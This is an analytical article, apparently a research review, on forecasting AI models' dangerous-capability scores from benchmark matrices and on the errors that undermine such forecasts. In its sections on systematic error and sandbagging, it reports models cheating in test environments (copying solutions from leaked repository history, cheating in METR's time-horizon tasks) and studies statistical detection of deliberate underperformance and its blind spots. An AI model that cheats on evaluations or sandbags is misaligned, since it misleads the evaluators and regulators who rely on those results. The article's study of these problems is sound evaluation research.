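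The same pattern appears in real data. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. But when Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it to fill in leaderboards, the predicted top 10% on a typical benchmark contained only 72.4% of the true top 10%, even though some scores on each leaderboard were already known.

An overall median can also hide the tests that are hardest to predict. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applied a similar check to benchmarks for agents and found a typical error of 6.3 points. The error was 16.8 points on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, and 22.1 on ResearchCodeBench, which tests whether models can write the code behind research papers. Both are closer to the hazards in biology and AI research than most benchmarks, though neither tests dangerous capabilities.

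### Recall, false alarms and calibration

Recall at the threshold is the share of models crossing it that the predictor flagged in advance. In the example, recall is 0 out of 1. The false alarm rate is the share of models below the threshold that the predictor flagged, which is 0 out of 8.

Evaluators can reduce misses by acting on a lower predicted score, but this can raise more false alarms. Flagging every model with a prediction of at least 50 would catch Willow but also raise one false alarm, for Rowan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework that uses a similar margin. The framework's "alert thresholds" are meant to give warning when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment.

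Recall matters more when the prediction determines whether anyone runs the test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a new model's benchmark scores, which cost less to obtain than trials with human participants, to forecast how much the model would help someone cause harm. Researchers would run the human trials only when the forecast passed a set threshold or as spot checks. If the forecast wrongly cleared a model, the mistake could go unnoticed unless researchers happened to spot-check that model.

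Few models have crossed any dangerous-capability threshold, so recall is hard to measure. A predictor that caught five out of five crossings could still have a true recall as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show that its recall is at least 90%.

Predictions should also be calibrated, so that about 20% of the models given a 20% chance of crossing do cross. Zeng and Papailiopoulos produce 90% prediction intervals for BenchPress, but intervals that contain 90% of ordinary scores could still miss most record-breaking ones, where calibration matters most.

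A second model estimates how reliable each prediction is. Among the 20% of predictions it rates most reliable, the median error is only 1.83 points. One of its inputs is how widely a benchmark's scores vary, so if every model has scored close to zero on a hazard test, it could rate predictions for that test as highly reliable just before the first model passes.

Threshold measures don't reflect how far above the threshold a model scores. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found a related effect in language models that forecast events in simulated worlds. More capable models did better on yes/no questions, with a correlation of 0.45 across 27 models. On matched questions about quantities, scored on the whole range of predicted values, they did worse at the longest forecasting distance, with a correlation of −0.42. The single-threshold score missed large errors at the top of the range. A check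 for hazards should report recall, false alarms, and the size of the errors on the highest scores.

### Prediction evaluations

People make predictions about untested behaviour too, often without recording them. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes testing how good those predictions are. He calls this a prediction evaluation. In his main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model:

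1. The developer submits the model with its evaluation results.
2. The regulator builds a new set of tests in the same category, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer in detail, in a controlled setting where the developer can't run them.
4. The developer predicts, for each test, whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

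Poor predictions would suggest that the developer doesn't understand how its results generalise. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes/no questions as the sign of poor understanding. That standard works only if the model passes about half the tests. If it fails 95% of them, a developer who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. A matrix method could be an inexpensive substitute for that group. A developer with full access to its model should be able to beat an estimate based on public scores.

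Chan notes that underestimating a capability may be worse than overestimating it. But if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers have a reason to exaggerate every forecast. Measuring false alarms as well as recall would expose the exaggeration. Chan also suggests grading the reasoning behind the predictions.

He is unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile, since a regulator could run more tests and skip the predictions. A prediction evaluation still requires running the tests it uses, but it gives evidence about how far to trust the same forecaster on tests that nobody runs.

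### Freezing the data before a known crossing

The check that best fits dangerous capabilities goes back to a known first crossing, removes everything published afterwards, and asks what the predictor would have forecast. Claude Mythos Preview's completion of the 32-step network attack is a possible case, because AISI named the model and recorded how far an earlier model got. The check would have these steps:

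1. State the threshold, for example finishing the attack in at least one of ten runs.
2. Remove every score published after the day before the new model's release, using the date of the score and not the date of the model.
3. Choose the method, its settings and any probe benchmarks using only the remaining data.
4. Add the new model's scores on a few ordinary benchmarks that an evaluator could have run in the first days.
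5. Record the predicted chance of a crossing, then compare it with what happened.
6. Repeat this for the other models and hazard tests of the period, including those where no model crossed. Without them there is no false alarm rate.

BenchPress can't use a column of zeros, so the matrix would have to record the average number of steps each model completed instead of whether it finished. Even then, the forecast might be vague. For example, if the forecast were 20 of the 32 steps, with a plausible range of 12 to 28, and every step were equally hard, the model's chance of finishing a given run could be anywhere from 10% to 77%.

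When a method is tested on past models, hindsight is harder to remove than data from after the forecast date. People designing the test already know which model crossed the capability threshold, and may prefer methods that would have predicted it. A language model used as the predictor may have read about the result in training. Recording forecasts before the next model is released avoids both problems, though researchers would have to wait for the outcomes.

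A brief search found no published check of this kind for a dangerous capability, though one may exist. The closest work found is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which forecasts when a capability will appear during a model's training run. It uses measurements from the run instead of a score matrix, and it fixes its forecasting rules publicly before collecting the data. It also includes 18 training runs that the researchers prevented from acquiring the capability, so any forecast of success would be a false alarm. It produced no false alarms on these runs, but with only 18 of them, the actual rate could still be as high as 15%.

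## What do missing and wrong results do to the predictions?

Checking predictions against held-out scores assumes that the recorded scores are right, and it covers only tests that somebody ran and published. Both limits matter for dangerous capabilities, where results are scarce and testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do. Most of the figures below come from ordinary benchmarks.

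### How empty is the matrix?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos first collected 4,493 scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the cells. After merging near-duplicates, they removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, and repeated this until everything left met both conditions. The result was their main matrix, with 23.3% of its cells filled. They also tried other minimums:

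| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models × benchmarks | Scores kept | Cells filled | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 181 × 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% | 4.92 |
| 10 | 16 | 112 × 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% | 4.79 |
| 15 | 8 | 84 × 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% | 4.63 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 × 110 | 1,885 | 35.0% | 4.05 |
| 15 | 12 | 61 × 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% | 3.92 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 × 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% | 3.83 |

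A denser matrix usually gives smaller errors but covers less. The densest one in the table keeps about a third of the scores and 53 of the 304 benchmarks. But the matrix with 28.6% of its cells filled did slightly worse than the one with 23.3%. The 28.6% matrix kept models with as few as 10 scores, so the number of scores per model may matter more than the overall share of filled cells.

All of these minimums would exclude a hazard test with five published results. The low errors in the bottom rows therefore apply to well-covered benchmarks, and an evaluator predicting results on a rarely run test has to use the sparse data.

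The share of model-benchmark pairs with a public score is also falling. By late August 2026 the unfiltered collection had 8,713 scores for 283 models on 712 benchmarks, which covers 4.3% of the possible pairs. The number of scores had nearly doubled since May, but the number of possible pairs had more than tripled.

A few extra results on a test can improve predictions a lot. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, hid 10 scores on each, and revealed between five and 20 of the others. The last column below shows the typical width of a range that contains the true score 80% of the time.

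| Known scores on the benchmark | Median error (points) | Width of 80% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.83 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 4.96 | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.93 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.69 | 23.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first five extra results. With only five, a prediction of 50 would have a range of about 34 to 66, which is too wide to tell whether the model crosses a threshold of 60. These are popular benchmarks, and a new hazard test could be harder to predict even with the same number of results.

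### When the gaps are not random

Some methods can provably recover a low-rank matrix from a fraction of its cells. The standard proofs assume that every cell is equally likely to be missing, so the known cells are a fair sample of the whole matrix. With enough known cells, every row and column also has some results.

Evaluation data breaks this assumption because popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, but less-tested models have almost no scores on less-used benchmarks. Statisticians call gaps "missing not at random" when they depend on the missing values themselves or on what people chose to test.

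If evaluators run a hazard test only on models with high general scores, a prediction method can partly correct for the missing results, because the matrix contains the general scores that determined which models were tested. Correcting is harder if a developer withholds a result because of the result itself, since nothing in the matrix shows that the missing score was unusual.

The invented example below has six models. A seventh model scores 90 on the general test, and an analyst wants to predict its hazard score.

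| Model | General test | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 15 |
| D | 60 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 30 |
| F | 80 | 55 |

A straight line fitted to all six models predicts a score of 57 for the new model. If the developers of D and F withhold their results because the scores look alarming, the line through the other four predicts 40, so the prediction falls from above a threshold of 50 to below it. If the developers of A and C withhold theirs instead, because the scores are unimpressive, the line predicts 54.

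Held-out checks can't reveal this problem, because an analyst can hide and predict only the results that developers published. The method could predict those well and still be far off on the withheld ones. MatrixFormer was trained on artificial matrices with gaps of this kind, which may help if developers' real choices about what to publish follow similar patterns.

### Which scores are easiest to predict?

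BenchPress's error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times its error for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, and eight had a clear effect on both percentage error and error in points:

| Factor | Effect on error |
|---|---|
| Scores on the benchmark vary widely between models | Higher |
| More models have taken the benchmark | Lower |
| A strongly correlated benchmark is in the data | Lower |
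| The model has more known scores | Lower |
| A strongly correlated model is in the data | Lower |
| The training data includes recent models | Lower |
| The model reasons at length before answering | Lower |
| The model has high scores overall | Lower |

All eight remained significant after a correction for running many tests. Model size had no clear effect, but only 25 models had published sizes. How well a benchmark fitted the two-factor pattern had no consistent effect either.

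Several of these factors make results on dangerous-capability tests harder to predict. The tests have few results, and a test of an unusual skill may not closely resemble any public benchmark. The last two factors look more encouraging because evaluators care most about strong reasoning models, but a strong model may be easy to predict because it scores near the ceiling on many ordinary benchmarks, which leaves little room for large errors. Its score on a hard hazard test could be anywhere in the range.

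Some of these results come from removing data and measuring the change, which is good evidence of a cause. The last two, and the one about score spread, are only correlations.

### Random error weakens correlations

Even when a test is sound, luck affects the result. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30% and an evaluator runs it 20 times. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so results from 10% to 50% would be unsurprising. Running it 80 times would halve the standard error. A model that fails all 20 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

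A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error has one of 10 points, the reliability is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the reliability falls to about 0.6.

Random errors on two tests are unrelated to each other, so they spread out the scores on each test without making the two sets of scores move together. This weakens the correlation, an effect called attenuation:

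observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the skills behind a general test and a hazard test correlate at 0.9, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The observed correlation will be 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.62. Knowing the general test score then reduces the uncertainty about the hazard test score by only 22%, instead of the 56% it would with perfectly reliable tests.

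Part of this loss comes from luck in the hazard score itself, which no method can predict. The general score correlates with the true hazard skill at 0.9 × √0.8 = 0.80, so knowing it shrinks the uncertainty about that skill by 41%. Checking a method against noisy held-out scores therefore makes it look worse at estimating skill than it is.

An analyst can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but small samples make this unreliable. In the same example, an observed correlation of 0.75 would give an estimate of 1.08, which is impossible for a correlation. Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added, as happened in Wang and colleagues' comparison of agent-safety tests.

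Random error in the known scores also flattens the fitted line. If their reliability is 0.8, a hazard score that really rises by one point for each general point will appear to rise by 0.8. The flatter line suits predictions for a model similar to those in the data, since an unusually high score is probably partly luck, but its predictions are too low for a new model from a much stronger generation. If that model's general score is 40 points above the old average, the line predicts a hazard score 32 points above average instead of 40.

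### Systematic error

Systematic error pushes results in a consistent direction, so extra runs don't remove it. The way evaluators set up a test is a common cause. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found large differences between results for the same model:

| What changed | Benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | GPQA Diamond | Between 74% and 80% |
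| Agent software, with GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Agent software, with Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Company running GLM-4.6 | GPQA Diamond | From below 40% to about 80% |

Companies that run open models for customers sometimes cut answers short, return empty replies or allow shorter answers than they advertise. Epoch AI found that these faults affect new models more than established ones. This is a particular problem for prediction because an evaluator would start by running a few cheap tests on a new model. Both probe sets that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend include GPQA Diamond, so a badly run model would look weak on that test, and BenchPress would carry the error into its predictions for the other tests.

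Choosing one source for each score still leaves a mixture of test set-ups. When sources disagree, Zeng and Papailiopoulos rank the developer's release announcement first and independent leaderboards last. They acknowledge that developers' figures may be optimistic, but they accept the mixture because requiring a single set-up would leave too few scores to work with.

Faulty questions also cause wrong results. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which can raise scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, after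 finding errors in 42% of them.

BenchPress's main matrix dates from May 2026, so its FrontierMath scores come from the uncorrected version. If a faulty question lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the predictions can still be accurate. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos note, their method faithfully predicts the scores of a badly built benchmark. Problems arise when someone interprets the predicted score as a measure of capability, or adds results from the corrected version to the same column.

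The errors in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath went uncorrected for a long time, even though both benchmarks attracted a lot of attention. Errors would be harder to find in a hazard test that its developers keep secret to prevent misuse, because only a few people can inspect it.

Test environments can also let models cheat. The Decoder gives the example of IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A set-up mistake had left the software's complete history available, including later fixes, and the model copied the solutions from there.

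Even when evaluators notice cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in eight, cheats in six and fails in six. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57% if they discard the six cheating attempts, and 70% if they count cheating as success.

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, faced this choice in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR didn't consider these figures robust. If a developer set a threshold of 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would depend only on how cheating was counted.

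### Why recorded capability is often too low

Errors on ordinary benchmarks raise some scores and lower others. On hazard tests, refusals, weak elicitation and sandbagging (when a model deliberately underperforms) all lower the recorded capability.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge and refusal separately in four models from 2024. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the models almost never refused. To test refusal, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

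| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Share of dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If an evaluator had recorded only how many of the dangerous requests each model answered correctly, and their answers were as accurate as on the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 36%, o1 about 9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 7%. From these scores, o1's chemistry knowledge would look similar to Claude's, when it was similar to GPT-4o's.

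Turning off refusals isn't always easy. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's tests of Llama 3.1 "without guardrails" still produced refusals, and that Anthropic didn't specify how often its "low-refusal" models refused. In early 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on. AISI's later tests on Zero Energy show that some evaluators now get models with certain safeguards off. A matrix that covers several years will therefore mix results from models with their safeguards on and models with some of them off.

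The effects of these problems multiply. If a model can solve 60% of a test's tasks, refuses 40% of them, and has tools that bring out 80% of its ability on the rest, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 29%. Running the test 1,000 times would give a very precise estimate of that 29%, not of the 60% the model can solve.

Averaging results from several evaluators doesn't remove the error either. If three teams record 29%, 35% and 41% because each has a different weakness in its set-up, their average is 35%, which is further from the true 60% than the best result. Using the highest score is often better, but random error can make that score too high. If five teams have equally good set-ups and their random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average.

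Bowen and colleagues recommend treating capability results as lower bounds. In a score matrix, an analyst could do this by entering "at least 29" instead of 29, so the prediction method isn't penalised for a higher estimate. But lower bounds alone don't determine how high the estimate should be. A result is a lower bound only if the evaluator has ruled out cheating, leaked answers and lenient grading, all of which can make a model look more capable than it is.

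Checking predictions against held-out scores won't reveal an error that lowers scores across the whole matrix. If most scores on a hazard test are too low because models refused, a method will learn to predict low scores, and its predictions will match the held-out scores because most of those are too low as well.

### Can statistics detect sandbagging?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests two ways of detecting deliberate changes in behaviour. The experiment gave models 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, with a prompt stating that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some versions of the prompt called for caution on every request, and others only on one category of harm or on requests containing a trigger phrase.

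The first method flags unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones, even when the total score looks normal. With the false alarm rate set at 10%, it caught 90% of the models that changed their behaviour in one category and 97% of those that responded to a trigger. It caught only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model.

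The second method estimates the model's ability again from 40 questions and compares the result with an earlier estimate. It caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout. Using both methods together caught 94% to 97% of each type, though it probably raises more false alarms than either method alone.

This is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities than it sounds. The models pretended to be safer by refusing more, and nobody tested whether the methods could detect a model that hides a skill. The models were also following a prompt, and one that had learned to underperform might vary its answers more carefully. The second method needs an honest earlier result, which a newly released model won't have.

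An evaluator can use a score matrix to spot results that may be wrong. If a model's other scores predict 55 on a hacking test but it scores 15, the evaluator should look for refusals, broken tools or sandbagging before recording the result. The model may just be bad at hacking, so the evaluator should rerun the test rather than replace the score with the prediction.

### Remedies for random error

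Added assumptions, called priors, made the estimates for AdvBench questions more stable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a similar improvement on HarmBench, where the top 25 questions kept 76% of their discrimination with priors and 38% without them.

Priors only help with random error. If a question has a faulty answer key that marks the same models wrong in both halves of the data, its estimated discrimination will look stable.

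Disagreement between methods is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. The small neural network that rates the reliability of BenchPress's predictions uses this disagreement as an input, along with facts about the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the disagreement by comparing BenchPress with 12 other strong methods and two versions of BenchPress that use different penalties. The median error is 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, 2.51 for the top two-fifths and 3.10 for the top three-fifths.

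However, the 12 other methods are fairly similar to BenchPress. Five use the same kind of factorisation but transform the scores differently, four are versions of Soft-Impute, and three average the scores of similar models. All of them learn from the same matrix, so if refusals have lowered every score on a hazard test, the methods will agree on a prediction that is too low, and their agreement will make it look reliable.

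Conformal intervals turn past errors into a range for a new prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divide each held-out error by the size of error that their network expected, and find the ratio that 90% of the cases stay below. If that ratio is 3 and the expected error for a new prediction is 4 points, the range is the prediction plus or minus 12 points. The typical widths were:

| Share of scores the range should contain | Width (points) |
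|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 |
| 90% | 27.0 |
| 95% | 35.4 |

These ranges show the risk of large misses much better than the median error of 4.63 points does. If the errors followed a single bell curve with that median error, a 95% range would be about 27 points wide instead of 35.

The method allows any distribution of errors, but it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. That is doubtful for empty cells, because people left them empty for a reason. The ranges also describe recorded scores rather than capabilities. If the recorded scores on a hazard test are all 20 points too low, ranges that contain 90% of them may contain few of the scores the models are capable of.

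### Remedies for systematic error

Correcting systematic error takes new measurements, such as retesting models with faulty questions repaired, without safeguards, or with several kinds of agent software. To save money, an evaluator could try measuring the effect of a correction on a few models and applying the average to the rest. For example, if switching off safeguards raises five models' scores by an average of 20 points, the evaluator might add 20 points to a sixth model's score.

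Correcting one model's score for refusals using another model's results works only if refusals lower both scores by similar amounts. In a rough calculation from Bowen and colleagues' data, refusals lower GPT-4o's score by about 36 points and o1's by about 63, although the two models have similar knowledge. A correction based on GPT-4o would leave o1's score about 27 points too low.

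## When can a predicted result stand in for a test?

An evaluator could use a predicted score to choose which tests to run first, to skip a test, or to declare that a model lacks a capability. If the prediction is wrong, using it to order tests only delays a test, but using it in place of a test can let a dangerous model through. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such predictions almost entirely on ordinary benchmarks, so the worked figures below illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for real hazards.

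### Choosing which tests to run first

Predictions are easiest to defend when they are used to decide which tests to run first, because the evaluator can correct a mistake by running the test later. That decision should rest on the chance that the model crosses a threshold, which depends on the prediction's uncertainty as well as the predicted score. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the predicted score is 52, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 8 points. The threshold is one standard deviation above the prediction, so the chance of crossing it is 16%. A prediction of 40 with a standard deviation of 20 gives the same 16%, so an evaluator who ranked tests by predicted score would put off the second test even though it is just as urgent.

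The order of testing should also depend on stakes and costs. With the invented figures below, the biology test should come second, even though it has the lowest chance of a crossing.

| Test | Chance of crossing | Loss from a missed crossing | Cost of the test | Expected loss per dollar of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 16% | $10 million | $50,000 | $32 |
| Biology | 3% | $100 million | $200,000 | $15 |
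| AI research | 10% | $10 million | $500,000 | $2 |

The main objection to ordering tests by prediction is that evaluators may skip the tests at the bottom of the list without ever deciding that they were unnecessary. This could happen when outside evaluators have only about a week with a model. Their data will also come mostly from tests with high predictions, so it will include few cases where a low prediction was wrong.

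Running a random sample of the low-ranked tests helps, but not much if crossings are rare. If three of the skipped tests would have shown a crossing, an evaluator who spot-checks a random 10% of the skipped tests has a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three.

### Skipping a test

Replacing a test with a prediction helps most when the test is slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes forecasts from benchmark scores partly because a trial with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers release new models faster than that.

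Skipping the cyber test in the table saves $50,000 but risks a loss of $10 million, so it pays only if the chance of a crossing is below 50,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.5%. At a predicted score of 52, the expected loss is $1.6 million, 32 times the cost of the test. In a normal distribution, 0.5% of cases fall more than 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 21 points here. The evaluator should therefore skip the test only if the predicted score is at least that far below the threshold, at 39 or lower.

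Real errors may have heavier tails than a normal distribution. BenchPress's typical ranges for 80%, 90% and 95% coverage extend 9.8, 13.5 and 17.7 points either side of the prediction. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 gives 10.3, 13.2 and 15.7, which is close for the first two but too narrow for the last. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell shape with more extreme values, closely matches all three when scaled by 6.4 points. Switching to it lowers the chance of crossing the threshold only slightly at a prediction of 52, from 16% to 14%. At a prediction of 39, it raises the chance from 0.5% to about 1.6%, three times what the evaluator can accept.

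| Loss from a missed crossing | Highest acceptable chance | Margin needed, normal errors | Margin needed, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.5% | 21 points | 29 points |
| $1 billion | 0.005% | 31 points | 99 points |

A margin of 99 points is impossible with a threshold of 60, so in the last case the evaluator should always run the test. The true margin for a hazard test could be larger or smaller than these estimates, because they rely on a curve fitted to much more common errors and the ranges come from ordinary benchmarks. Even so, the calculation shows that a small median error isn't enough to justify skipping the test, because the decision depends on errors that occur at most once in 200 predictions.

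The example also assumes that the test detects every crossing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) examines weaker tests in a theoretical model. When the chance of detecting a danger dropped to 10% above a certain capability level, the evaluators in one scenario missed the threshold crossing about 40% of the time. A test that detects only 60% of crossings is less valuable, so skipping it would make sense only if the chance of a crossing were below 0.8%, and the margin, assuming normally distributed errors, would shrink to 19 points. This is a better reason to improve the test than to rely on the prediction.

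### What a direct test adds

The prediction in the example has a standard error of about 8 points, the same as a direct test with 39 tasks at a score near 52. Adding tasks reduces the test's random error, to 5 points with 100 tasks. But the prediction's error comes partly from assuming that the new model follows the pattern of older ones, and if that assumption is wrong, more runs on other tests won't correct the error.

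Unlike a prediction, a direct test also produces transcripts, which an evaluator can read to see whether the model refused, cheated or failed at the last step.

Predictions can still help interpret a small test. Suppose the model's true success rate on a dangerous task is either 1% or 10%, and it fails all 20 attempts. The failures multiply the odds of the higher rate by (0.90 / 0.99)²⁰, or 0.15. If the evaluator initially considered the two rates equally likely, the chance of the higher rate falls to 13%. If results from similar models had already put that chance at 10%, it falls to 1.6%. The evaluator still runs the test, but a badly mistaken prediction would still produce false confidence.

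### Declaring a capability absent

In AI safety, an inability argument is a claim that a model can't cause a given harm. Sometimes the claim needs no test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can't process audio because of how its developers built and trained it. Limits on dangerous capabilities are rarely that clear, so developers usually cite a model's failures on a set of tasks as evidence.

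*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true for that argument to work. Evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm and brought out its full ability. Their proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous task, must be necessary steps toward it, so that a model that fails them can't succeed by another route. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify them all for an AI acting on its own. They propose that regulators stop development when a developer can't justify these assumptions.

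An argument from a predicted failure depends on all these assumptions and on the prediction being right. Still, a developer can't test everything, and a model that scores below a thoroughly tested one on every related benchmark probably lacks the capabilities that the tested model lacks. That is a reasonable basis for expecting a capability to be absent, but it is much weaker evidence than repeated failure in tests of that capability.

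In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided statistical test to assess the claim that a capability is absent. The test starts by assuming that the capability is present, meaning that the model succeeds at least as often as a threshold rate p₀. The evaluator runs n independent trials, counts k successes, and can conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if k or fewer successes would be unlikely at p₀.

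When every run fails, the calculation is simple, because a model with success rate p₀ has a (1 − p₀)ⁿ chance of failing n runs in a row. The earlier limit of 14% for 20 failed runs, at 95% confidence, comes from this formula, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 only 4.9% of the time. Twenty failures don't rule out a 10% rate, which would produce them 12% of the time. The table shows how many runs an evaluator needs to rule out lower rates.

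| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

An evaluator also needs enough statistical power, here meaning a good chance of confirming that a safe model is safe. A model with a true success rate of 3% fails all 29 trials only 41% of the time, so a 29-trial test that allows no successes would usually fail to clear it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

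Their sequential procedure reduces the cost by checking the evidence after every trial. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, credits to Wald (1945). The evaluator chooses an unsafe rate and a safe rate, say 10% and 1%, and keeps a running ratio of how well each explains the results:

- The ratio starts at 1.
- Each failure multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, in favour of the safe rate.
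- Each success multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1.
- If the ratio reaches 19, the evaluator stops and concludes that the rate is below 10%.
- If it falls to 1/19, they stop and conclude that the model isn't safe.

These limits keep the chance of each mistake to about 5%. A model that never succeeds passes after 31 trials, and one that succeeds twice in the first 19 fails immediately. If the true success rate is 1%, the test takes about 40 trials on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 61. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

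Testing many capabilities at once gives an evaluator more chances to wrongly declare one absent by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, each test must meet a 0.5% limit instead of 5%, which raises the minimum from 29 trials to 51. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that the same correction can hide real risks, because the human trials it discusses start by assuming that the model gives no extra help, and a stricter test makes it harder to show otherwise. When a test instead starts by assuming that the capability is present, the correction makes it harder to conclude that the model is safe.

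Very rare events are much harder to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 trials with one that does so once in 2,000. Seeing no harmful output in 520 trials multiplies the odds that the tested model is the worse one by only 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability to about 44%.

If a predicted success rate is 3% and the typical error is several percentage points, the true rate could be 1% or 10%. An evaluator needs to know which before declaring the capability absent.

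### Inference from similar models in practice

Companies and regulators already infer a model's risk from similar models, usually by comparing them directly instead of fitting a matrix. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must arrange independent external evaluations, according to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They can claim an exemption if they can't find a qualified evaluator, or if they show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is one of the criteria for similar safety.

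The code's safety chapter, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduce it, also lets a company leave its risk report on a similarly safe or safer model unpublished. It defines a similar model as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", based on public or private information available to the company. (Affordances here means the tools and access that a model has.)

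The rule resembles a nearest-neighbour prediction with a single neighbour. It is sensible for a smaller or lightly modified version of a tested model. It is less reliable for propensities, since models with similar knowledge scores can differ a lot in how often they refuse. The choice of reference model also matters. If each new model can score three points higher than the last and then becomes the next reference, scores can rise 30 points over ten releases without any single step looking important. Keeping the original reference would prevent this.

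Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies releasing the weights of a 32-billion-parameter coding model, which lets anyone download and modify it, by comparing it with three open models. Meta tested all four and concluded that its model adds no frontier risk beyond what already exists. It scored 63.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the others scored between 61.4% and 70.5%, and solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, where the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines.

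Those results are better evidence that the model is about the same as existing models than that it is safe. With 40 challenges, a result of 25% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could miss a real difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that human trials use equivalence tests, which require evidence that any difference falls within limits chosen in advance. The same standard would suit this comparison. Meta also acknowledges that it didn't try fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes, as somebody with the weights could.

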